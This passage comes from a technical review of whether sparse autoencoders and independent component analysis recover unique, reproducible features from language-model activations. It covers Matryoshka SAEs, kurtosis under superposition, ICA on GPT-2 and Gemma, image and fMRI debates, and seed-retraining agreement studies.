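x = A₁s₁ + … + Aₘsₘ

where each sⱼ is now a vector of sources that may depend on one another in any way. For any invertible matrix B, replacing sⱼ with Bsⱼ and Aⱼ with AⱼB⁻¹ changes neither the data nor the independence of the groups. At best, then, the data fix the subspace spanned by the columns of each Aⱼ. Fabian Theis proved in 2006 that they do fix these subspaces if no group splits further into independent parts and the data contain no independent Gaussian part.

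Such a model could put "animal" and "dog" in one group and the two coordinates of hue in another. But dogs also occur with owners, parks and vets, and those occur with other things. If the groups must be strictly independent, most of the concepts in a language model may end up in a single group, and we can learn little about that group from the theorem. The model also doesn't allow superposition, because the dimensions of the groups must add up to the dimension of the space.

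Other work keeps individual sources but weakens the assumption that they are independent. Mesters and Zwiernik (2022), in *Non-Independent Components Analysis*, consider sources sᵢ = τηᵢ, where the ηᵢ are independent and τ is a random strength that all the sources share. The sources are uncorrelated but tend to be large together, so Comon's theorem does not apply. We can instead assume that a fourth-order average is zero whenever a source appears in it an odd number of times. For example, this requires E[s₁³s₂] to be zero but does not restrict E[s₁²s₂²].

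Suppose two whitened sources satisfy E[s₁³s₂] = E[s₁s₂³] = 0, and rotating them gives u and v with E[u³v] = E[uv³] = 0. Expanding the last two averages shows that the rotation must be by a multiple of 90 degrees, which only swaps the sources or flips their signs, unless E[s₁⁴] = E[s₂⁴]. If these fourth moments are equal, odd multiples of 45 degrees also work. Every angle works if, in addition, E[s₁⁴] = 3E[s₁²s₂²], as is true of all spherical distributions with finite fourth moments. So if the two fourth moments differ, the zero averages determine the axes even when the sources are dependent.

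Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025) prove in *Beyond independent component analysis* that pairwise mean independence identifies the mixing matrix for almost all sources that satisfy it. Pairwise mean independence means that knowing one source doesn't change the expected value of another, though it may change its spread. If we drop this assumption for even one pair, the statistics of any single order above the second generally no longer identify the matrix.

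Under this weaker assumption, non-Gaussianity is not enough to identify the sources. If two speakers have the same Laplace distribution, their normalised sum and difference are dependent but mean independent, so they also satisfy the assumption. To identify the axes from fourth-order statistics alone, the sources must all have different kurtoses. Third-order statistics are enough if at most one source has zero skewness, a condition that may suit features that are never negative.

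ICA and both of these relaxations assume that individual sources are uncorrelated, so they can't return nested concepts such as "animal" and "dog" as separate sources. If 10 per cent of tokens concern animals and 2 per cent concern dogs, the two features have a correlation of 0.43.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

Matryoshka SAEs change the training objective to suit hierarchies. The loss sums the errors from reconstructing the activation with the first few atoms alone, with a larger set that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. If "animal" is among the first atoms, switching it off for dogs would worsen the reconstruction at the smallest level, which discourages absorption.

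But the smallest level is a narrow SAE, so it is prone to hedging. In the hedging paper, Chanin and colleagues give each level its own weight so that the two errors partly cancel. With one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level gave nearly perfect results. In Gemma 2 2B, they used five levels and gave each one 0.75 times the weight of the next larger level. This improved several measures but not all. They also show that one weight per level can't always balance every hierarchy at once.

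In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested several types of SAE, each with 4,096 atoms, on 16,384 artificial features in 768 dimensions. They arranged two thirds of the features in hierarchies and added further correlations. They scored each atom as a detector of its closest feature, using a measure that penalizes both false alarms and misses and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Matryoshka SAEs did best, at about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the information needed to detect those features was present in a linear form.

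SAEs that use matching pursuit to choose their active atoms one at a time had the lowest reconstruction error but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, the reconstruction error of these SAEs fell further and their feature recovery got worse. In Nelson and colleagues' synthetic data, a step-by-step search made the codes of two fixed dictionaries agree more closely. Evidently, a better search for codes does not ensure that training finds the right atoms.

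Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the SAEs and their training are at fault, because the data satisfy the linear representation hypothesis by construction. This conclusion is only partly justified, since the SAEs had a quarter as many atoms as there were features, and such a shortage encourages them to mix features. The benchmark also counts a general feature and its special cases as separate true features, but whether they are separate in a real network is in dispute.

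## Measuring non-Gaussian directions in data and in language models

For a real network, unlike for artificial data, we don't have a list of the true features. But we can measure whether the shape of the activation distribution differs between directions, and any argument for special axes requires that it does.

### Why most directions look Gaussian

Tossing a thousand fair coins and scoring each as +1 or −1 gives the coordinates of a point. Along any one coordinate, the data take only two values and have an excess kurtosis of −2. Along a random direction, each value is a weighted sum of all the scores in which no single coin has much weight, so the distribution is very close to Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of about −0.006.

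Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, prove that most projections of high-dimensional data look Gaussian if most data points lie at about the same distance from the centre and most pairs of points are nearly perpendicular as seen from there. The coordinates don't have to be independent. If the distances vary, a typical projection looks like a mixture of Gaussians of different widths, as Duembgen (2024) notes in *Projection pursuit via kernel mean embeddings*.

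Projection pursuit, which Jerome Friedman and John Tukey introduced in 1974, searches for interesting projections of the data. Peter Huber argued in 1985 that these are the least Gaussian ones. *The kurtosis of normal variance-mean mixtures* (2026) lists clusters, outliers and rare extreme events as things a large excess kurtosis may reveal. But two clusters of equal size have a negative excess kurtosis, so a search for high values alone would miss a feature that is present half the time. ICA is a form of projection pursuit that looks for a whole set of axes at once, which are perpendicular after the data is whitened.

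A search through many directions can also find some that look non-Gaussian only by chance. *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (2026) cites a 2018 result by Peter Bickel and colleagues that, in high dimensions, even samples of Gaussian data look non-Gaussian along some directions. For example, each of N samples from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions lies about √d from the centre. Along the direction pointing at one of these samples, that sample alone adds about d²/N to the average fourth power of the projections. With 1,000 dimensions, the excess kurtosis along this direction is about 1 for a million samples and about 10 for 100,000.

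### What superposition does to the signal

Suppose that 10,000 independent features of equal variance lie along random directions in 1,000 dimensions. Each is active 1 per cent of the time, with a Gaussian amplitude, which gives it an excess kurtosis of 3/0.01 − 3 = 297. If we read the activations along a direction w of length one, feature j contributes with weight cⱼ = w·aⱼ, where aⱼ is its direction. The excess kurtosis of the reading is

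κ(w) = 297 · Σ cⱼ⁴ / (Σ cⱼ²)²

For a random w, cⱼ² averages 1/1,000 and cⱼ⁴ averages 3/1,000², so their sums over the features are about 10 and 0.03, and κ is about 297 × 0.03/10² = 0.09. If w is the direction of a true feature, that feature has a weight of 1 and the others have random weights as before. The sums become about 11 and 1.03, and κ is about 297 × 1.03/11² = 2.5.

The feature's kurtosis has fallen from 297 to 2.5 because the feature supplies only an eleventh of the variance along its own direction. Tilting w away from the features that interfere most would raise this share to about a tenth and the kurtosis to about 3. A kurtosis of 2.5 still clearly distinguishes the feature from random directions. With a million samples, it also exceeds the value of 1 that a search could produce by chance, but with 100,000 samples it would not exceed what chance could produce.

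The signal weakens quickly as we add features. With 100,000 features in the same space, the kurtosis along a feature direction is only 0.04, and we would need about 25 million samples to bring the chance value down to that level. Rarer features are easier to find. If each of the 100,000 were active one time in a thousand, the kurtosis would be 0.38.

### ICA on language models

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) looked for non-Gaussian directions in three small language models: GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each layer, they collected a million residual-stream activations from random positions in a collection of texts and ran FastICA on them. They used log-cosh as the contrast function, which gives extreme values less weight than kurtosis does.

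They first divided each activation by its length, because a few tokens with very large activations made the algorithm unstable. If the data are centred on the origin, this step also removes the high kurtosis that varying lengths alone would give every direction.

FastICA adjusts its directions until they stop changing, and the usual rule rejects the whole fit if a single component keeps moving. Only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers passed this rule with raw activations, and 8 passed with normalised ones. Liu and Han also accepted a layer if 95 per cent of its components had settled, which raised the number to 10, and they flagged the remaining components as unstable. For layers that still failed, they halved the number of components until the fit passed. The unstable components may lie in a subspace where the data have the same distribution in every direction, which would leave FastICA no particular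 direction to converge to. Even a settled component could differ if FastICA started from another point.

In each layer, they then compared the excess kurtosis of the ICA components with that of 32,768 random directions and of the atoms of published SAEs. Random directions were close to Gaussian, SAE atoms were clearly less so, and ICA components were the least Gaussian. ICA's result is unsurprising, since it searches for non-Gaussian directions. The comparison may also favour ICA, because reading an activation along an SAE atom picks up interference that a whitened reading partly cancels. The SAE result is more informative because nobody fitted those atoms to this sample. Chance therefore can't explain their kurtosis, and the distribution of normalised activations does have a different shape in different directions.

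Many of the most non-Gaussian components respond to single words. To measure how much text a component depends on, Liu and Han gave the model only the last few tokens, ending with the target, and recorded the shortest passage, up to 11 tokens, that put the component back among the 15 strongest with its original sign. A GPT-2 component for the word "after" had a kurtosis of 298 and needed one token. A component for repeated section headers had a kurtosis of 23 and needed 7.7 on average. The rank correlation between kurtosis and this length was between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. Ranking directions by kurtosis therefore favours narrow, local features over those that depend on context.

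### Do the components mean anything?

Liu and Han drew 50 settled components at random from each model. For each one, annotators read the strongest examples, proposed a label, and wrote sentences to test it. A component for "after" scored −22.7 on "The puppy ran after the ball" and +1.5 when "through" replaced "after". A component for video-game language scored 21.5 on a sentence about fighting a dragon but 0.2 on a similar sentence about leaving before dinner. Of the 150 components, 127 received a high-confidence label and 8 had no clear one. A second annotator wrote new test sentences for the 127 labels and found 121 supported and 6 partly supported.

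These tests show that the components respond to new text, so they are not accidents of the sample. They don't show that ICA's axes are easier to interpret than other directions, because the annotators labelled no random directions for comparison. The labelling procedure also affects how many features are judged interpretable. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), one author judged 50 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, mixed with other kinds of features, without knowing which were which. This author saw ten texts per feature and found 35 of the 50 uninterpretable. Liu and Han's annotators gave high-confidence labels to 43 of 50 ICA components from the same model, but they knew what they were labelling and could test their guesses.

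The components also change sensibly with context. In a paragraph that used "bank" four times, GPT-2's input vector for the word was the same each time. By the tenth layer, the strongest components at the first financial use included one for investment, while those at "sitting on the grassy bank" included ones for sitting and body movement. At "a bank of earth", they were partly financial again, because "of earth" comes too late to affect the vector for "bank" and the preceding words were about counters and vaults.

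*Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) studied text-embedding models, which turn whole passages into vectors, and found ICA components whose top words were about Finnish translation or French places. On some other datasets, the top words had no clear theme.

Sparse probing tests the axes more directly. It selects the few coordinates that best separate two classes of text and trains a linear classifier on only those. On eight datasets from the SAEBench benchmark, ICA was competitive with published SAEs and consistently better than PCA. In Gemma's twelfth layer, ICA also beat two small Matryoshka SAEs. When ICA keeps every dimension, its components carry nearly the same information as PCA's, so its advantage over PCA must come mostly from the choice of axes.

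Liu and Han also removed the components most associated with a class and measured the effect on classifiers for that class and for others. ICA was more selective than the SAEs when a small or moderate number of components were removed. When more were removed, the SAEs were as selective as ICA and sometimes more so, since they have many more atoms to choose from. Liu and Han caution that this second test is sensitive to its settings.

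ICA and SAEs agree only partly on which directions they find. Full agreement would be evidence that the directions do not depend on the method. For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the SAE atom with the largest absolute cosine similarity. Across models, the median for the 50 labelled components was 0.42 to 0.44, the lowest value was 0.08 to 0.10, and the highest was 0.68 to 0.75. With 30,000 random atoms in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the best match would have a similarity of about 0.15. The typical match is therefore well above chance, but two directions with a similarity of 0.43 are still about 65 degrees apart.

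Some disagreement is unavoidable, because ICA can return at most one component per dimension and makes the components perpendicular after whitening. If ICA's components matched 1,000 of the 10,000 features in the example, the closest perpendicular set would have an average similarity of 0.85 with the true directions. Perpendicularity alone would not explain a median of 0.43, at least in that idealised case.

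SAE features and ICA components also differ in how long they stay active within a sentence. In a sentence about withdrawing money, SAE features mostly peaked at single tokens, while some ICA components stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check" and "cash". When an SAE feature matches an ICA component, the component can help correct the feature's label. On Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, one Gemma SAE feature was labeled "positive affirmations and encouragement", but its nearest ICA component responded to narratives about women. In test sentences, the feature's activation was 99.5 for a woman passionate about books and beauty, 77 for a man with the same interests, and 41 for a man passionate about cars and football.

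### The radial structure of natural images

Researchers had earlier applied ICA to small patches of natural images and obtained filters that respond to edges at a particular position and angle, much like cells in the primary visual cortex. *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* notes that one can obtain such filters either by assuming sparse responses or by maximising kurtosis, though the filters differ in some respects from cells measured in macaques. Because the filters were easy to interpret and resembled cells studied independently of ICA, they seemed to confirm that ICA had found the true components of images.

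But the edge filters do little to make the coordinates independent. In *Factorial coding of natural images*, Bethge (2006) reports that the filters improved on simpler methods by less than 2 per cent. In *Natural Image Coding in V1*, Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009) compared ICA with whitening followed by a random rotation. Whitening removed a large amount of statistical dependence between pixels, and the ICA rotation increased that reduction by only 3.2 per cent for colour images and 2.4 per cent for grey ones.

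They then fitted a spherical distribution, which has no preferred axes. It fitted better than ICA, even though it had only two parameters and the ICA model for colour patches had a rotation with more than 10,000 free angles. Compared with random axes, the spherical model saved 0.28 bits per coordinate in colour and 0.29 in grey, while ICA saved 0.16 and 0.09.

They also tested directly whether the ICA coefficients are independent. They shuffled each coefficient separately among the image patches, which preserves its distribution but destroys any dependence on the others, and then projected the shuffled data onto random directions. The resulting distribution was nearly Gaussian, as expected for a sum of many independent parts. The same projections of real patches have a sharp peak and heavy tails, close to a Laplace distribution, so the ICA coefficients of real patches cannot be independent.

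Lyu and Simoncelli (2009), in *Nonlinear Extraction of Independent Components of Natural Images Using Radial Gaussianization*, traced most of this dependence to the length of each data point. Some patches have high contrast and others low, which makes all the coefficients large or small together. After filtering and ICA, kurtosis hardly changed with direction for neighbouring pixels, but it did for distant pixels, as it does for independent sources. They then rescaled the whitened data points, without changing their directions, so that their lengths followed the distribution expected for a Gaussian. For pairs less than 16 pixels apart, this removed nearly all the dependence, whereas ICA gave no improvement over PCA at small separations. For distant pairs, rescaling could increase the dependence. They had found similar radial structure in sounds in *Reducing Statistical Dependencies in Natural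 Signals Using Radial Gaussianization* (2008).

However, larger patches were not perfectly spherical, because their kurtosis varied between directions more than sampling error could explain. This helps to explain how ICA can find edge filters reliably even though most of the non-Gaussianity is the same in every direction. But the filters are not independent sources, so Comon's theorem doesn't show that they are the right answer.

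The same objection doesn't apply in the same form to language models. Liu and Han divide activations by their length, which has roughly the same effect as Lyu and Simoncelli's rescaling. The normalised activations are nearly Gaussian along random directions but not along ICA components or SAE atoms, which is the opposite of the pattern in images. Because this result covers only normalised activations, we can't infer from it how much of the non-Gaussianity in the raw activations is radial. It also doesn't show that the ICA components are independent, which one could check by shuffling their scores as Eichhorn and colleagues did.

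### Independence or sparsity?

Researchers have argued over whether ICA's success in brain imaging depends on independence. Functional MRI records activity over time in thousands of small volumes of the brain. ICA describes the recording as a sum of spatial maps, each with its own time course, and assumes that the maps are independent across the brain. In *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence* (2009), Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues point out that there is no physical reason for this assumption, and argue that the two most widely used algorithms, InfoMax and FastICA, work because the maps are sparse.

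They tested this on pairs of artificial maps, each with one active rectangle. In one test, the rectangles covered 15 and 20 per cent of the area and overlapped by the amount that made the maps independent. Both algorithms failed to separate these maps, but they succeeded when the rectangles did not overlap, even though the maps were then dependent. When the rectangles covered 4 or 5 per cent of the area, both algorithms succeeded wherever the rectangles were.

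Daubechies and colleagues then showed three volunteers two flashing wedges on a disc. Each wedge covered a third of the disc, so the two were independent within it when they overlapped by a third of their area. Making the wedges independent made little difference to how well the algorithms recovered the corresponding brain maps. Including more of the surrounding brain made both maps sparser and usually improved recovery.

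Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) replied in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*. They calculated that the medium-sized rectangles gave sources with excess kurtoses of only 0.26 and 0.09, and larger ones gave 0.001 and 0.08. These sources also had two peaks, while the algorithms' settings suited sources with one peak and heavy tails. A more flexible ICA algorithm separated independent sources of every size. FastICA did best when the active region covered most of the map. Those maps were among the least sparse by Daubechies and colleagues' definition, but they had a kurtosis of 5.6.

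The reply by Calhoun and colleagues explains the failures convincingly. Daubechies and colleagues had already found that a more flexible algorithm could separate the independent rectangles. But the new simulations in the reply used only independent sources, so they did not explain why the standard algorithms also succeed with dependent sources. Calhoun and colleagues say only that this was already well known.

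Part of the disagreement is over what counts as sparse. A map that is active almost everywhere is sparse if we count departures from its usual value, but not if we count active points. Kurtosis is high either way, and it predicts FastICA's results in these simulations better than either independence or the size of the active region. Liu and Han used the same algorithm, so the interpretability of their components is no evidence that the components are independent.

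## Retraining experiments: do the same features come back?

If a network's activations determine a single dictionary, an SAE should find it from any random initial weights. To test this, researchers train several SAEs on the same activations, usually in the same order, and change only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They then check whether the SAEs learned the same atoms.

An SAE's atoms come in no particular order, so the twelfth atom of one run may correspond to the nine-thousandth of another, and researchers have to pair them up first. They usually measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two atoms, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. One can then count the pairs whose cosine reaches a threshold, usually 0.7, or average over all pairs. The average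 is the mean correlation coefficient,

MCC = (1/m) Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, a′ᵢ)|

where m is the number of atoms and a′ᵢ is the partner of aᵢ in the other run.

At a cosine threshold of 0.7, two atoms can count as the same feature even if the angle between them is as large as 46 degrees. Chance would not produce such a match in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but the threshold can hide absorption. In the earlier example, the atom for dogs moved from d to (a + d)/√2, which has a cosine of 0.707 with d. If one run had absorbed "animal" into "dog" and another had not, their dog atoms would still count as the same feature.

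We also need to compare the average with chance. In the earlier synthetic test by Song and colleagues, two random sets of 16 directions in 8 dimensions would have scored about 0.6. The TopK autoencoder scored 0.97, well above chance, but the L1 autoencoder scored only 0.63, which means it had found almost nothing.

### Two studies of Pythia-160M

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the atoms of two SAEs twice, once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction. They counted an atom as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each pairing. For an MLP (the part of a transformer layer that contains the neurons) in Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 32,768 atoms shared 42 per cent of them by this strict count. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 atoms, the figure was 30 per cent.

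More runs reduced the disagreement only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the atoms in a typical run still appeared in none of the other eight. A single run can therefore miss features, including some that are easy to interpret. For example, one of the unmatched atoms responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest available partner, with a cosine similarity of 0.10, responded to fragments of words.

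Paulo and Belrose also found that the overlap fell when they used more atoms or let more of them be active at once, and rose with longer training. The overlap was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs.

Song and colleagues got a more encouraging result for the same language model. They trained SAEs with 16,384 atoms on its residual stream and reported a mean correlation coefficient of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs. They found nearly the same value for Gemma 2 2B.

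Part of the difference comes from how the studies measured similarity. An average cosine of 0.80 could mean that every pair has a cosine of 0.80, or that a third of the pairs match perfectly and the rest fall just short of 0.7, so the shared fraction (pairs above 0.7) could be anywhere from 33 to 100 per cent. Song and colleagues' breakdown narrows this range. In their TopK SAEs, 83 per cent of pairs had a cosine above 0.58, and at least half must have exceeded 0.7 to produce the reported average. They compared only decoder directions, whereas Paulo and Belrose's count also required the encoders to agree.

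The remaining gap probably comes from the SAEs. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with half as many atoms on a different part of the network. They also tried several settings for each type of SAE and reported the highest agreement, so 0.80 reflects a good choice of settings and is not a typical value.

The two studies rank the methods in opposite orders, and the measures they use don't account for this. Song and colleagues put TopK first and the standard L1 type last, at 0.47. Dead atoms, which are never active, are a likely reason. Training hardly moves such an atom from its random starting point, so it matches nothing in the other run and lowers the average. The L1 SAEs in this study had more dead or nearly dead atoms than the TopK ones.

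### Which features come back

With only two runs, we can't tell whether an unmatched atom is rare or unique. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 atoms and 64 active at a time. For each atom in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, an atom had a match in about 75 per cent of the other runs. They classed 52 per cent of the atoms as stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and 10 per cent as unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The reproducibility figure is therefore 75 or 52 per cent, depending on whether we average over runs or count only the atoms that reappear in nearly all of them.

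SAEs with an L1 penalty did better on this test, as Paulo and Belrose had found. At about the same sparsity, 81 per cent of their atoms were stable and fewer than 1 per cent unstable. But they explained only 83 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 89 per cent for TopK.

The unstable atoms contributed less to the language model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed sets of atoms from the reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. Removing stable atoms damaged its next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable atoms were active on only 0.18 per cent of tokens, against 0.44 per cent for stable ones, but removing four times as many more than made up for this difference. Automatic descriptions mentioned a "substring", such as "Tro" at the start of a word, for 39 per cent of unstable atoms and 11 per cent of stable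 ones. Descriptions of stable atoms more often mentioned phrases.

Although the unstable atoms differed from run to run, they lay in similar regions of the space. Gerasimov and colleagues approximated one run's unstable atoms using the main directions of another run's unstable atoms, and this worked almost as well as using the first run's own main directions. Bhalla and colleagues had predicted a pattern like this for continuous concepts, where different runs may learn different atoms within the same subspace. But their subspaces have only a few dimensions each, while the unstable atoms in GPT-2 effectively fill 450 to 500 of its 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable sets of the same size. Overlap between such large regions is only weak evidence that the runs find the same small subspaces for individual concepts.

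To show how a shared subspace could cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built data from 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, with eight active at a time. Twenty of the features lay in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but atoms in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that atoms with many close neighbours were more likely to reappear than isolated ones. They had expected crowded atoms to be less stable, as they should be if real SAEs worked as described above. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 atoms on a 512-dimensional layer of Pythia-70M and measured crowding as each atom's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowding predicted stability better than any of the five other statistics they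 took from a single run, including how often the atom was active.

A crowded atom might pass the threshold merely because the other run has some atom nearby. Lim and colleagues checked this by comparing when the matched atoms were active. The median correlation was 0.90 with 64 active atoms, and 0.95 in the most crowded tenth of the dictionary. The median correlation for the second-best match was at most 0.03. Both runs had therefore recovered the same individual atoms even where atoms were crowded, so packing many features into one small subspace is unlikely to be the main source of instability in these SAEs.

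Fewer atoms were stable when k, the number of active atoms, was larger. Lim and colleagues called an atom stable if it had a match in both of the other two runs. By this measure, 64 per cent of atoms were stable at k = 64, 56 per cent at k = 128 and 3 per cent at k = 256. In the last case 69 per cent of the atoms were dead, but even among the live ones only about 16 per cent were stable. One reason to expect low stability at k = 256 is that the uniqueness theorem for sparse codes requires at least 2k dimensions, so 256 is the largest k it allows in a 512-dimensional space. The many dead atoms suggest that training had also gone badly.

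Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, studied the same layer of the same model and found almost no agreement. In their ordinary TopK SAEs, fewer than 2 per cent of features passed Paulo and Belrose's strict test. The average cosine with the best match was also low, at most 0.32 compared with 0.79 for Lim and colleagues, so the strictness of the test is not the main reason for the low figure. These SAEs had twice as many atoms as Lim and colleagues' SAEs and were trained differently.

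When Jedryszek and Crook added a small penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights, the shared fraction of live atoms rose to about 35 per cent. But in one such SAE with 40 active atoms, only 1,699 of the 16,384 atoms remained live. They suspect that much of the improvement came from having fewer live atoms, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 atoms might learn similar features.

| Study | Model and number of atoms | What it measures | Agreement |
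|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 | Pairs that match by encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 | Same | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 | Average cosine of pairs, best settings | about 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | Average share of other runs with a match | 75% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192, k = 64 | Atoms with a match in both other runs | 64% |
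| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M, 16,384, no weight penalty | Live atoms that match by encoder and decoder | under 2% |

### Changing the size of the dictionary

Patrick Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs do not find "canonical units of analysis", meaning a unique and complete set of features that cannot be broken down further. According to Gerasimov and colleagues' summary of the results, the features changed with dictionary size, and features from dictionaries of different sizes could be merged. A second SAE trained on the atoms of the first could also split them into further features, which suggests that the atoms were not basic units.

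Dictionary size also affects how well runs of equal size agree, but not always in the same direction. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the number of atoms from 16,384 to 65,536, the unstable share fell from 22 to 9 per cent in the fourth layer of GPT-2 but rose from 6 to 47 per cent in the seventh layer of Pythia-160M.

Song and colleagues showed with synthetic data that extra atoms can reduce agreement between runs. When they gave an SAE 160 atoms to represent 80 true features, its average match with the true features was 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. Several atoms can approximate one feature well, and different runs learn different ones. The comparison with the true features also uses only the 80 atoms that fit best, while the comparison between runs includes the surplus atoms. Low agreement between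 runs therefore doesn't always mean that they missed the true features.

With 80 atoms for 800 features, the scores were 0.75 against the truth and 0.60 between runs. Random directions would already score about 0.67 and 0.5, because the data had only 20 dimensions.

Even perfect agreement between SAEs of one size would not show which size to use. Two SAEs with 16,384 atoms could learn identical dictionaries, while two with 65,536 atoms both learned a different one. The features would then be repeatable at each size but would still depend on the number of atoms someone chose.

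### Ties, failed searches and scarce data

Two runs can produce different dictionaries because more than one dictionary is optimal, because training got stuck before reaching an optimal one, or because there was too little data to tell the candidates apart. Only the first case is non-identifiability, and neither better training nor more data of the same kind can resolve it.

Scarce data explains little of the disagreement in GPT-2. The unstable atoms were each active on an average of 0.18 per cent of tokens, or 1.8 million of the billion training tokens. When Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training length from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8 per cent. Scarcity may matter more for very rare features. The rarest group that Song and colleagues measured had an average cosine similarity of only 0.51 between runs, compared with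 0.96 for the most frequent group. Features in the rarest group occurred between about 50 and 1,200 times during training, but they made up only 127 of the 16,384 atoms.

The usual experiment is also bad at detecting a shortage of data. All the runs train on the same tokens, so the same features can come back because of accidents in that sample. Training each run on different text from the same source would reveal whether this had happened.

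Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to local optima, dictionaries that no small change can improve even though a better one exists elsewhere. The SAE loss is non-convex, so it can have many of them. But a loss with several tied optima is also non-convex, so non-convexity alone doesn't show whether the search failed or the features are non-identifiable. Comparing the final losses would help. If one run ends with a clearly lower loss, the others stopped at local optima. If all end with the same loss, they may have reached tied optima or just local optima with similar losses, so the cause remains unclear.

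There is good evidence that training fails to bring some SAEs to their optimum. Agreement between runs rises with longer training, and many SAEs have thousands of dead atoms. The two studies of Pythia-70M also suggest this. They found average cosines of 0.79 and 0.32, and a modest difference in size seems unlikely to explain that gap if both sets of SAEs had reached their optimum.

Near ties in the loss, however, better explain the unstable atoms in GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE of the same size. The loss evidently differs little between a dictionary with unstable atoms and one with almost none.

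The artificial plane shows that the method can produce such a tie even when the data reveal the features' directions. About a third of the data points contain exactly one of the plane's 20 features, and the directions can be found from these points. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered them by selecting points on which the SAE used one unstable atom, subtracting the stable atoms' contribution and clustering what remained. But when they put the improved atoms into the SAE, froze them and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction did not improve. The true atoms may have a slightly lower loss in principle, which would make the optimum unique, but training would favor them only weakly.

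### ICA on retrained networks

In all these experiments, researchers retrained the SAE and kept the network fixed. Nelson and colleagues compared separately trained networks, using ICA to choose the axes for each. For two copies of ResNet-18, an image classifier, reordering the coordinates alone left an error of 0.382. ICA reduced the error to 0.312 and the best rotation reduced it to 0.206, so ICA achieved 40 per cent of the best rotation's improvement. For Pythia-160M, as described earlier, it achieved a quarter.

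ICA was run on each network separately, so its partial success is evidence that the two networks share some special axes. The shortfall is harder to interpret, because FastICA may have stopped at a poor local optimum, or some directions may be so nearly Gaussian that they have no preferred axes. The networks themselves also differ, and no choice of axes could remove the error that remained after the best linear map.

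In a smaller experiment, Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders on images of handwritten digits and controlled how much the decoder could stretch or shrink distances. With less distortion, the two autoencoders' representations agreed more closely after the best rotation, as the group's theorem predicts. Some disagreement between networks is therefore present before ICA or an SAE is used to find axes.

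### Agreement on the wrong features

Features that return in every run can still be wrong, because every run has the same objective. With nested concepts, for example, perfectly trained runs would all learn the same absorbed atoms. Retraining therefore tests statistical identifiability but not structural identifiability.

Choosing settings for high agreement could make the features worse. Song and colleagues found the highest agreement with 20 active atoms in Pythia-160M, the lowest number they tried, and with 80 in Gemma 2 2B. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found signs that Gemma's atoms mix several features when fewer than about 200 are active, and such mixtures can recur reliably across training runs. Song and colleagues want researchers to report agreement routinely, but they warn that high agreement with poor reconstruction may mean that too few atoms are active.

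A shared starting point can also produce agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. Other researchers had reported matching features in SAEs from neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, and some of those matches may be due to the shared seed. Lim and colleagues likewise suspect that using the same data order made their runs easier to match.

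When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. So the stable features in the trained model depend on something that training put into the activations. This does not show that GPT-2 uses those features one at a time, because two SAEs can learn the same direction even if no later layer uses it.

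## Changing the data or the network: whose structure is found?

All the SAEs in a retraining experiment learn from the same activations, so we can't tell from their agreement whether the features come from the network or from the text. ICA and sparse dictionary learning use only the distribution of activations, which depends on both.

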